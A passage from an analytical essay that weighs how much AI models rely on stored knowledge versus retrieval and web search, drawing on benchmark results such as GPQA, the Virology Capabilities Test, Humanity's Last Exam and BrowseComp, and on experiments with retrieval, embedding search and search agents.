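| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 94.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96% |

Anthropic lists tools separately for several other tests but mentions none for GPQA, so its GPQA score is probably closed-book. Each Diamond question is worth half a percentage point. Mythos Preview missed about 11 questions and Astra about 8, a difference too small to rank the two.

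*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives the 65% and 34% as human scores on Diamond, but they match the figures for the full set. Choosing questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong must raise the specialists' score on the subset and lower the outsiders'. Subtracting 65 from 94.5 therefore overstates Mythos Preview's lead over specialists, at almost 30 points. Its lead over outsiders with the web is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

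### What the outsiders lacked

On the full set, outsiders with the web scored 31 points below specialists. They may have failed to find the necessary facts, failed to understand them, or run out of time or interest. A researcher could separate these causes by giving the outsiders one kind of help after another and measuring how much each raised their score. The table shows two ways this could turn out. Only the first row is a real result.

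| Help given, added in turn | Invented case A | Invented case B |
|---|---|---|
| The web for half an hour | 34 | 34 |
| Every fact the question requires | 40 | 56 |
| A tutor who explains the facts | 58 | 61 |
| A week per question and a large reward | 65 | 65 |

Missing facts account for 6 of the 31 points in case A and 22 in case B, and both cases fit the published scores equally well. The order also matters, because outsiders who got the week first might find the facts and teach themselves the subject, and all 31 points would then be attributed to the extra time.

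Some evidence from models favours case A. In *VeRA*, GPT-5.1 scored 86.4% at high reasoning effort, while the version tuned for chat scored 69.9%. Kimi K2 scored 73.5% and its reasoning counterpart 79.9%. These versions may differ in other ways, but the gaps are much larger than the 2.3 points that reasoning added, on average, to scores on Li's closed-book test of plain facts. GPQA therefore seems to depend heavily on reasoning, and a list of facts would not have been enough for most of the outsiders to succeed.

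Stored knowledge still matters on GPQA. A specialist who recognises which equation applies to a problem is also relying on memory, though not for the kind of thing people usually look up. Some textbooks that explain such methods are free online, but learning a method from a page takes much longer than reading a melting point. A model has already learned such methods, and its score fully reflects that.

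### Virologists with the web

GPQA's outsiders could have failed because they didn't understand what they read, which is less likely to hold back people working in their own field. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) compares models with expert virologists who could use the web but not language models. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, its 322 questions cover practical laboratory knowledge, including tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing the work. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* notes that the questions are also meant to be hard to answer by searching.

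The table combines SecureBio's result for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with figures from the Mythos Preview card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
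| Claude Opus 5 | 59% |

Models from other companies also score high. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 52% for both Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an expert average of 21.1%. The figure for Opus 5 is slightly high because Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training and reported the best score.

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who took the test. However, SecureBio often gave experts only some of the questions, so an individual's score may be based on only a few answers. On another SecureBio biology test, the only expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

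The scoring rule makes the difference in knowledge look larger than it is. A question can have several correct options, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. If each question offered five statements to accept or reject, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get 0.74⁵ = 22% of the questions right. Someone who was right 90% of the time would score 59%. The models would still be ahead, but the virologists would know far more than a score of 22% suggests.

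This test set comes closer than the others discussed here to testing Amodei's 2023 claim that models can supply some information that is not on Google or in textbooks. The result is consistent with the claim but does not establish it. The virologists may have missed pages that had the answers, and the models may have inferred answers that nobody has written down.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

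*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions on over a hundred subjects, including ecology, law and classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, partly for prizes of up to $5,000 a question. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. No group of people with web access took the exam for comparison, but the exam is useful here because developers report scores for the same model with and without tools.

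Phan and colleagues wanted questions that neither memory nor a quick search would answer, and they filtered submissions in several stages:

1. Contributors tried each question on leading models. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question if at most one succeeded. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers then chose the best.
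3. After the first release, the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but not without it. They examined each of these by hand and removed any whose answer was easy to find on the web.

The first stage largely explains why scores were so low at launch, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. In the last stage, the organisers deliberately removed questions that models had answered correctly only with search, so the exam probably understates how much search helps with hard questions in general. But they identified those questions using the search models of the time, and a current search agent may find answers those models couldn't.

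| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

These figures come from Anthropic's two system cards, which take the scores of other companies' models from published sources. The gain may not come from search alone, because Anthropic's models could also write and run programs as well as search and read web pages, and running programs may help with the exam's many mathematics questions. It is hard to guess from other tests how much it contributes. Without any search, Python tools raised Mythos Preview's score on a chart-reading test from 86.1% to 93.2%. On a set of research-level mathematics problems,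 tools raised Opus 5's score only from 90.8% to 91.3%.

Even with tools, each model still missed most of the questions it had missed without them. The net gain was between an eighth and just over a fifth of those questions. The questions they still missed may need better reasoning, depend on facts that aren't online, or have wrong answers in the key.

Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points without tools and by 11.6 with them. This drop of about a third would be expected if tools partly substituted for what the stronger model already had. But Mythos Preview also reasons better than Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of either lead came from stored facts.

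### Leaked questions and wrong answers

GPQA has been public since 2023, so a model may have trained on its questions and answers. A leaked answer is stored knowledge, but it helps with only one test question.

*VeRA* turned the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants and tested 16 models on both sets. The models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. If they had only memorised which answer went with which wording, their scores should have fallen on the variants. The paper doesn't treat this as a test of familiarity, partly because language models, not a program, checked the variants' answers. The tested models also date from 2025, so the result can't rule out leakage into the models that now score 95%.

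Leakage of test items into the training text doesn't always inflate a model's score. Most of the chart-reading test's questions and answers turned up in the training text despite Anthropic's efforts to filter them out. Yet when Anthropic altered 100 items so that the correct answers changed, Mythos Preview did better on the altered versions than on the originals.

A model with search can also find leaked answers while taking the test. When testing on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if it had been taken from such a source. Phan and colleagues also keep a private set of questions, which could show whether a model does well only on the public ones.

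Errors in the answer key would lower the scores of good models and people. In the last audit of Humanity's Last Exam, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers. A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. The original reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. If every disputed answer in the audit were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and Opus 5's 64.7% would be roughly three quarters of that maximum.

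Some disputed answers are correct, however. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a paper several decades old. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a reviewer can't check in the literature. Phan and colleagues included these partly to test knowledge that isn't readily indexed on the internet.

Errors are probably a smaller problem in GPQA Diamond. A model that scores 96% disagrees with the answer key on only about 8 questions. Few of the other answers in the key can be wrong, unless the model learned the key's mistakes from leaked copies or makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

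### How fair the contest is to people

Half an hour is a short time to learn enough quantum mechanics to answer a graduate-level question. The outsiders might have done much better with a week, a textbook and strong motivation. GPQA therefore measures how well capable people can answer after a short time on the web, and gives little evidence of how well they could do with much longer.

One reply is that models are useful partly because they are fast, and few questions are worth a week of searching. But the half-hour result is less relevant to a determined group with months to spend, and such groups matter most in the argument over weapons.

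The limits on models are also generous. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, or roughly two million words of reading and working, which is more than anyone could get through in half an hour.

The multiple-choice format rewards guessing and spares both people and models from having to think up possible answers. It may especially help people with a search engine, because the options supply technical terms that an outsider wouldn't have thought to search for. Ordinary research questions don't come with four candidate answers, so people with only the web might do even worse on the same questions without options.

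The tests also compare a model working alone with people who don't have one. It takes controlled trials to measure how novices do with a model's help.

### Answering questions and doing the work

LeCun's point that instructions are the easy part also applies to these tests. Anthropic says a perfect written protocol for a difficult virology procedure still leaves a significant gap, because even experts find the laboratory work hard. Phan and colleagues say a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

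The gap also appears in work done entirely on a computer. Opus 5 scored 59% on the virology test and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

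Three runs are too few to rank the models reliably. But Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck in elaborate checks of its own work, a weakness that a test of separate questions would not reveal.

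## Machine experiments that trade memory against retrieval

In a trial, researchers can give people a model or withhold it, but they can't change how much knowledge it stores. Researchers who train their own models can vary the stored knowledge and the searchable text separately, which brings them closer to the four-cell comparison that would isolate the effect of stored knowledge.

### How retrieval works

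Most retrieval systems follow the same five steps:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks, from a few dozen to about a thousand tokens long.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the software finds the chunks whose vectors are closest.
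4. The software inserts the closest few chunks into the prompt along with the question.
5. The language model answers, with the chunks as part of the text it is continuing.

An older method, BM25, uses keyword matching instead of vectors. It scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

*Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard system searches only once, before the model starts to answer. The system therefore can't look up anything the model turns out to need halfway through its answer.

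### Early results

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model that retrieves after every 64 tokens. It fetches chunks that resemble the text so far, along with whatever followed each chunk in its original document. With a store of nearly 2 trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text in a standard collection about as well as GPT-3 did, with 25 times fewer parameters. Retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, and the gain was roughly constant for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

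Some of this gain came from copying, because the store contained text that overlapped with the test. Borgeaud and colleagues removed close duplicates, measured the remaining overlap, and concluded that RETRO both copied passages and drew on them more generally. How well a model predicts the next word is also an indirect measure of how well it answers questions.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as "Who was the producer of [film]?", and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, GPT-3 scored 19% from memory and a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 on these questions when it could read one retrieved paragraph.

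Retrieval also made some answers worse. The table shows what happened when GPT-3 received a paragraph for every question.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval changed GPT-3's answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second, so the new errors usually happened because the paragraph was unhelpful. Most of these errors were on popular subjects, where GPT-3 could already answer from memory.

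A system that always chose correctly between memory and the paragraph would have scored 51%. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple rule of searching only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. The best version, in which GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph for the more popular subjects, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any system without such a rule. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the best models of 2026 recalled many obscure facts in Li's closed-book test.

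### Dividing text between training and a store

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train a model on all of it or keep some back for the model to search. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models of six sizes from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They also built searchable stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, using either documents held back from training or documents the model had been trained on. They tested the models on nine sets of questions covering obscure facts, school science and common sense, and supplied the five stored passages closest to each question.

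Singh and colleagues fitted the results with the formula

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and P is the loss without retrieval. The rest of the formula is the gain from retrieval. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per parameter gain more. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, δ was 0.81. A model a tenth of the size therefore gained about 10^0.81 = 6.5 times as much, given the same training per parameter and the same store.

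Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine sets, which suggests that retrieval partly replaces stored knowledge. But RETRO's gain was about the same at every model size, and a version of the formula with a constant gain fitted Singh and colleagues' data almost as well, with an average error of 7.0% instead of 6.3%.

Accuracy on the six multiple-choice sets showed the reverse pattern, rising more for larger models and for those with more training. Both results can hold at once. In an invented example, a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 5% and for a wrong option from 2% to 8%. The right answer is now five times as probable, but the model still picks the wrong one. A larger model might go from 30% to 40% and overtake a wrong option at 35%. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), the share of exactly right answers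 barely changed.

In this experiment, retrieval looks like a substitute for a larger model when measured by probabilities, but a complement when measured by the number of right answers. Neither result isolates the effect of stored knowledge, because the larger models are presumably also better at reading.

Singh and colleagues compared training on text with storing it for retrieval by calculating how many extra training tokens would have reduced the loss as much as one token in the store.

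| Training so far (tokens per parameter) | About 1 | About 10 | About 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.7 | 14 |
| School science (SciQ) | 0.20 | 12 | 79 |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 0.38 | 28 | 64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 678 | 1,217 | 1,951 |

Below about 5 training tokens per parameter, text was generally more useful for training, and above that it was more useful in the retrieval store. The CommonsenseQA figures are so high largely because extra training hardly helped on that set, so even a small gain from retrieval equaled the gain from a great deal of extra training. Developers now train far beyond this threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, but that is also far outside the range of this experiment.

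Two findings suggest that the passages did more than supply missing facts. A store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving documents already seen in training gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new ones. A random billion tokens from the web is unlikely to answer most obscure questions, and many of the retrieved passages that Singh and colleagues read were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Much of the gain probably came from passages that made the right sort of answer more likely.

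Sometimes a retrieved passage supplied the answer. One model, asked when anyone was last on the moon, answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 when given a passage about the Apollo programme. Retrieval helped least with school mathematics, where it returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Even adding the correct answer to the search query, which no real user could do, brought only modest gains on factual questions.

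The small models also relied on knowledge stored elsewhere in the system. The embedding model that found their passages had 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model reading them. For the 30-million-parameter model, encoding the store took about 12 times as much computation as training the model.

### Training facts into the weights

Other researchers have tried to put specific documents into a model's weights. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as writing a timeline or linking a new fact to familiar ones. The model then wrote new text in each of these ways, and the researchers trained a model on that text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about Wikipedia articles and company financial reports. All rows except the last use the 8-billion-parameter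 base version of Llama 3.1.

| Training and help | Wikipedia | Finance, finding information | Finance, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
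| No extra training, right document supplied | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama, right document supplied | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, training the facts into the weights worked as well as giving the same model the right document. On the finance questions, giving it the document still scored about 18 points higher. Lin and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap remains between answering from memory and answering with retrieval. They use the supplied document to represent perfect retrieval, which they say modern systems nearly achieve on these questions.

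The tie on Wikipedia may overstate the value of memory compared with retrieval. The untrained model missed a third of the questions even when the document it was given contained the answer, so it had trouble reading the document or answering in a suitable form. Training on study material may have taught the other model how to answer questions as well as the facts.

Learning these facts also got harder as the number of documents grew. The Wikipedia scores come from models trained on only the roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia articles behind the questions. Adding 16 times as many articles reduced accuracy substantially until Lin and colleagues changed the training settings and mixed in more ordinary text. They then trained a model on a trillion tokens of study material covering all of Wikipedia, and it scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored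 17.1%. The training method can therefore matter more than model size for recalling obscure facts.

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, got a much smaller gain from a different method. They trained an extra 1.5 billion parameters to imitate what a model would predict after reading retrieved Wikipedia passages. This raised the average share of exact answers across five question sets from 25.9% to 26.7%, without any retrieval when answering.

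These experiments provide three of the four cells needed to isolate stored knowledge. For the Wikipedia questions they are:

| | No document | Right document |
|---|---|---|
| Facts not trained in | 7.4 | 65.9 |
| Facts trained in | 66.3 | Not reported |

The missing cell would show whether storing a fact still helps a model that can also read it in the prompt. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made a similar comparison by training small sets of add-on weights on individual documents. The add-on weights alone did not consistently beat supplying the text, but using both gave the best results, with a clear advantage over text alone on questions that required combining several passages. This is evidence that stored knowledge can help even when the same information is in the prompt. However, the add-on weights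 were also trained on questions and answers about each document, so they may have taught the model how to answer as well as what the document contained.

Storing facts this way doesn't remove the need to find them. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, trained separate add-on weights for each of 150 films. With the film's own add-on, a model correctly answered 25% of new questions that had a single answer, such as who directed the film, compared with under 1% without it. An add-on for a similar film didn't help. A system could often find the right add-on by looking up the film's title, which is a simple kind of retrieval.

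### Where retrieval fails

Embedding search must summarise each chunk in a single vector, which limits what it can find. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long the vectors must be for some query to return any chosen set of k documents from a collection of n. They required every document in the set to score higher than every other document by at least 2γ, and proved that

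(number of possible sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where d is the length of the vectors. Queries for two different sets have to point in noticeably different directions, and only a limited number of such directions fit in d dimensions. With γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11^d. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs, so d must be at least 6, because 11⁵ is about 161,000 and 11⁶ about 1.8 million. For sets of 1,000 documents out of a million, d must be at least 3,296. Web-scale systems mostly use vectors shorter than 1,000, and the longest in research have about 4,096 numbers.

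The true requirement is higher than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, without requiring a model to compute them from text. Even then, 100 documents needed vectors with more than 18 dimensions to return every pair, while the theorem's minimum was 4. They also found that leading embedding models did badly on simple questions such as "Who likes apples?", where the documents listed what each person liked.

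Few real questions require a system that can return every possible combination, so this limit matters less for a single well-known fact than for questions with several conditions. Systems can avoid it by using several vectors per document, or by having a model read each candidate together with the question, which takes more computation. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) kept the questions and the reading model the same while the collection grew. The best search method depended on the collection's size, and BM25, the old keyword method, led at large scale.

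A second problem is that a useful page may not resemble the question. For a programming question, the right page might solve a different problem with the same method. *BRIGHT* (2024) tests such cases. Many of its questions come from the Stack Exchange forums, and the right pages are ones that good answers linked to. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains that annotators also used Google to find unhelpful pages on the same topic, and added them as decoys. The best system in 2024 scored 24.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards ranking the right pages near the top. Adding a language model's reasoning about the question to the query raised scores, but they stayed below 30.

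That improvement shows how stored knowledge can help retrieval, since a model that recognises which theorem a problem needs can search for it by name.

Su and colleagues note that a model can find the right passage and still not follow it if it contradicts what the model remembers. They attribute this partly to the fact that most remembered facts sit in one kind of layer, while a passage acts through attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens in a prompt to each other. Tang and colleagues found that adding document-specific weights made models follow the document more faithfully when the two conflicted. Whether that is desirable depends on the source. A model with outdated knowledge should follow a current page, but a model that remembers correctly should ignore a bad one. GPT-3 failed to ignore bad passages in this way on a tenth of PopQA.

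### Giving small and large models the same passages

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.9% and the 70-billion-parameter one 90.6% when both were given the right Wikipedia document. If the two models read equally well, this gap means that retrieval did not fully replace stored knowledge.

Failure to find the document can't explain this 25-point gap. But the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of stored knowledge, because the models differed in other ways too. The larger model had more stored knowledge, but it probably also read better, and it was trained to follow instructions, while the smaller one was a base model. The larger model may also have remembered some of the answers.

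*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models trained to follow instructions could come close to larger ones at answering questions about research papers, especially when the answers had to cite sources. Long or noisy passages hurt the small models more. Its authors call retrieval and size complementary, but being easily distracted by irrelevant text is a reading problem, which more stored facts might not fix.

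Researchers could keep remembered answers out of the comparison by asking about events that happened after the models were trained. Tang and colleagues built such a question set for their own experiments. If a larger model still did better with the same passages, its lead would have to come from better reading or from background knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term the passage doesn't define. Researchers could test for the effect of background knowledge by adding definitions to the passages and measuring how much the lead shrank.

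## Search agents and whether stored knowledge still matters

A search agent can reword a bad query or follow up a name it has just come across, which makes it far more powerful than a system that retrieves passages only once. Searching repeatedly also gives stored knowledge more chances to matter, because the agent must base every query on something it has read or already knows.

### How a search agent works

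Agents differ in detail, but most go through the same cycle:

1. The model breaks the question into parts and decides which to tackle first.
2. It writes a query and sends it to a search engine.
3. It reads the results, and may open some pages in full.
4. It notes what it has learned, drops or adds candidate answers, and writes another query.
5. When it is confident enough, or reaches a limit on time or text, it writes an answer and cites its sources.

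Repeated searching helps agents answer hard questions. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, tested an open program that wrote a single query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got none of 60 hard questions right. They then made the program list the clues in each question, write sub-questions, search for each one, and decide after every round whether to continue. The new version got 6 of the 60 right. Commercial systems from Anthropic and Google got none right, though a system with a true success rate of about 5% could also score zero on so few questions.

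### BrowseComp

The 60 questions came from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. Each question's writer started from the answer, such as a person or a television series, and chose several facts that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent over three decades in law enforcement. Checking a proposed series takes minutes, but finding the right one could mean going through hundreds. The writers made sure that another person couldn't answer the question within ten minutes and that OpenAI's systems at the time couldn't answer it.

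People do badly on these questions even when given much more time. In OpenAI's own test, people who could give up after two hours solved about 29% of them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports 30% for a different group, who had to keep trying for at least two hours.

The 2025 scores below are OpenAI's original results, and the 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Year | Web access | BrowseComp score |
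|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1 | 2025 | No | 9.9% |
| Deep Research | 2025 | Yes | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Yes | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Yes | 91.5% |

Web access alone raised GPT-4o's score by 1.3 points. The reasoning model o1, without web access, answered five times as many questions as GPT-4o did with it. The questions suit guessing and checking, since a model that remembers a few dozen short-lived series can test each against the clues without opening a page. But o1 also reasoned better than GPT-4o, so its lead can't be attributed to remembering more. Deep Research, which OpenAI trained to browse, scored far higher than either, which suggests that searching and reasoning help more when combined.

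The best 2026 scores are too close to rank. OpenAI reports 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists the same model at 92.2%. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested Claude Opus 5 with several search providers, and the best pairing scored 89.0%, with a margin of error of two to three points. The questions have been public since 2025, so some of the answers may have leaked into training text.

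### Separating the agent from its search engine

An agent's score on the live web depends on both its skill and the quality of its search engine. To separate the two, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the questions. An OpenAI model proposed pages supporting each known answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking and correcting them. The researchers also added pages that looked relevant but weren't. They dropped questions if nobody could assemble the evidence, so the remaining ones are probably a little easier.

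Every agent searched the same documents, once with the keyword method BM25 and once with embeddings.

| Agent | Keyword search | Embedding search | Searches per question (embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

A better search method raised every score and usually reduced the number of searches. When given all the evidence without having to search, GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% and Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.3%. This gap of about 10 points was 25 points when the models had to find the evidence themselves. Qwen3-32B's main problem was that it rarely searched, averaging less than one query per question even though it was instructed to use the search tool.

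Chen and colleagues also ran two open OpenAI models at different settings for how long they reason. With embedding search, the scores were:

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 13.4% | 34.6% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 24.9% | 42.9% |

Changing the effort setting does not change the model's weights, so none of the gain along a row comes from extra stored facts. That gain is about twice the gain from using a model six times as large, and the small model at high effort beat the large one at low effort. The larger model probably also reasons better, in which case the 8 to 12 points that size adds overstate the value of extra stored facts.

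### What memory contributes during a search

Agents use remembered facts to decide where to look. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to identify a musician from clues that included a "euphoric finale" and a country that joined the European Union in 1995. The agent guessed from memory that the style was progressive house and that the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria, and both guesses were right. But it searched only for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary search system returned pages about video game studios.

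An open agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 66% on the fixed collection when it used a search system that had been trained to read the agent's reasoning as well as its query. It scored 49% with the same system before this training and 34% with keyword search. The reasoning also summarized what earlier searches had found, so remembered facts account for only part of the gain.

*LiveBrowseComp* measured how often such guesses steer the search by tracing the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. The share rose above 60% late in the search. Some of this must be inference from the clues, but the agents were clearly doing more than following leads from page to page.

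Stored knowledge can also help an agent recognise a useful search result. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested an agent on 540 questions. Switching to keyword search cut the share on which the agent failed without ever seeing the right paper from 62% to 12%, but accuracy rose by only 7 points. In 277 cases the paper appeared in the results but the agent never opened it, and 167 of those runs ended because the agent hit a limit on text or turns. Knowing which title to open first would save some text and turns.

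An agent must also decide whether to search. *AdaSearch* (2025) trains a model to first judge whether its own knowledge is sufficient.

Researchers who want to measure how well a model searches often treat stored knowledge as a nuisance. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model could answer 37% of the paper's 3,869 test questions without retrieval, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers chose the Qwen model to write the final answers so that a good score would reflect good searching.

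### Questions too new to remember

*LiveBrowseComp* uses questions whose answers models can't have learned. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, drawn from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and reports of software flaws. It includes only questions that three people each tried and failed to solve within half an hour. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

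With search, the 11 models scored 28% to 43% on the new questions, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People using the web solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. GPT-5.4's lead over them therefore shrank from about 42 points on BrowseComp to about 12 on the new questions, whose answers it couldn't have remembered.

This comparison probably exaggerates what memory adds, because leaked answers would raise scores on the older set only, and the agents' search tool may cover recent pages less well than the search engines people used. But the test doesn't remove stored knowledge altogether, since the models could still use older knowledge to make sense of the new questions.

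The results for two of the models come close to the four-cell comparison that would isolate the effect of stored knowledge. MiniMax M2.5 produced far more BrowseComp answers from stored knowledge than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but it was worse at finding new answers.

| Test | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, no search, right in any of four attempts | 44.5 | 20.4 | +24.1 |
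| BrowseComp, search, right in any of four attempts | 73.0 | 69.8 | +3.2 |
| BrowseComp, search, average attempt | 60.4 | 61.4 | −1.0 |
| New questions, search, average attempt | 28.0 | 38.3 | −10.3 |

MiniMax's memory seems to have added roughly 9 points on BrowseComp even with search on. The two models scored almost the same there, although DeepSeek was better at searching, by about 10 points on questions that neither model could answer from memory. By this estimate, search replaced more than half of MiniMax's 24-point advantage in memory and left a useful amount. The top two rows alone make it look as if search replaced nearly all of it, because they don't account for DeepSeek's better searching.

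The estimate is rough because it rests on two models and mixes two scoring methods. It also assumes that MiniMax learned the answers from general training data, but it may have trained on the questions themselves. MiniMax was the smallest open model in the comparison, with 230 billion parameters, and larger models usually recall more obscure facts. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that broad knowledge can produce such scores without any leak, which is true but doesn't explain why the smallest model did best.

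### Judging pages and citing them

An agent has to decide which information to trust, and early models did this crudely. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that they relied too heavily on a page's relevance to the question. In *ClashEval* (2024), six leading models adopted wrong information from a retrieved page more than 60% of the time, even though their initial answers had been correct. They did so less often when the information was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their initial answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models, which were more likely to accept a wrong value the more plausible they had rated it beforehand.

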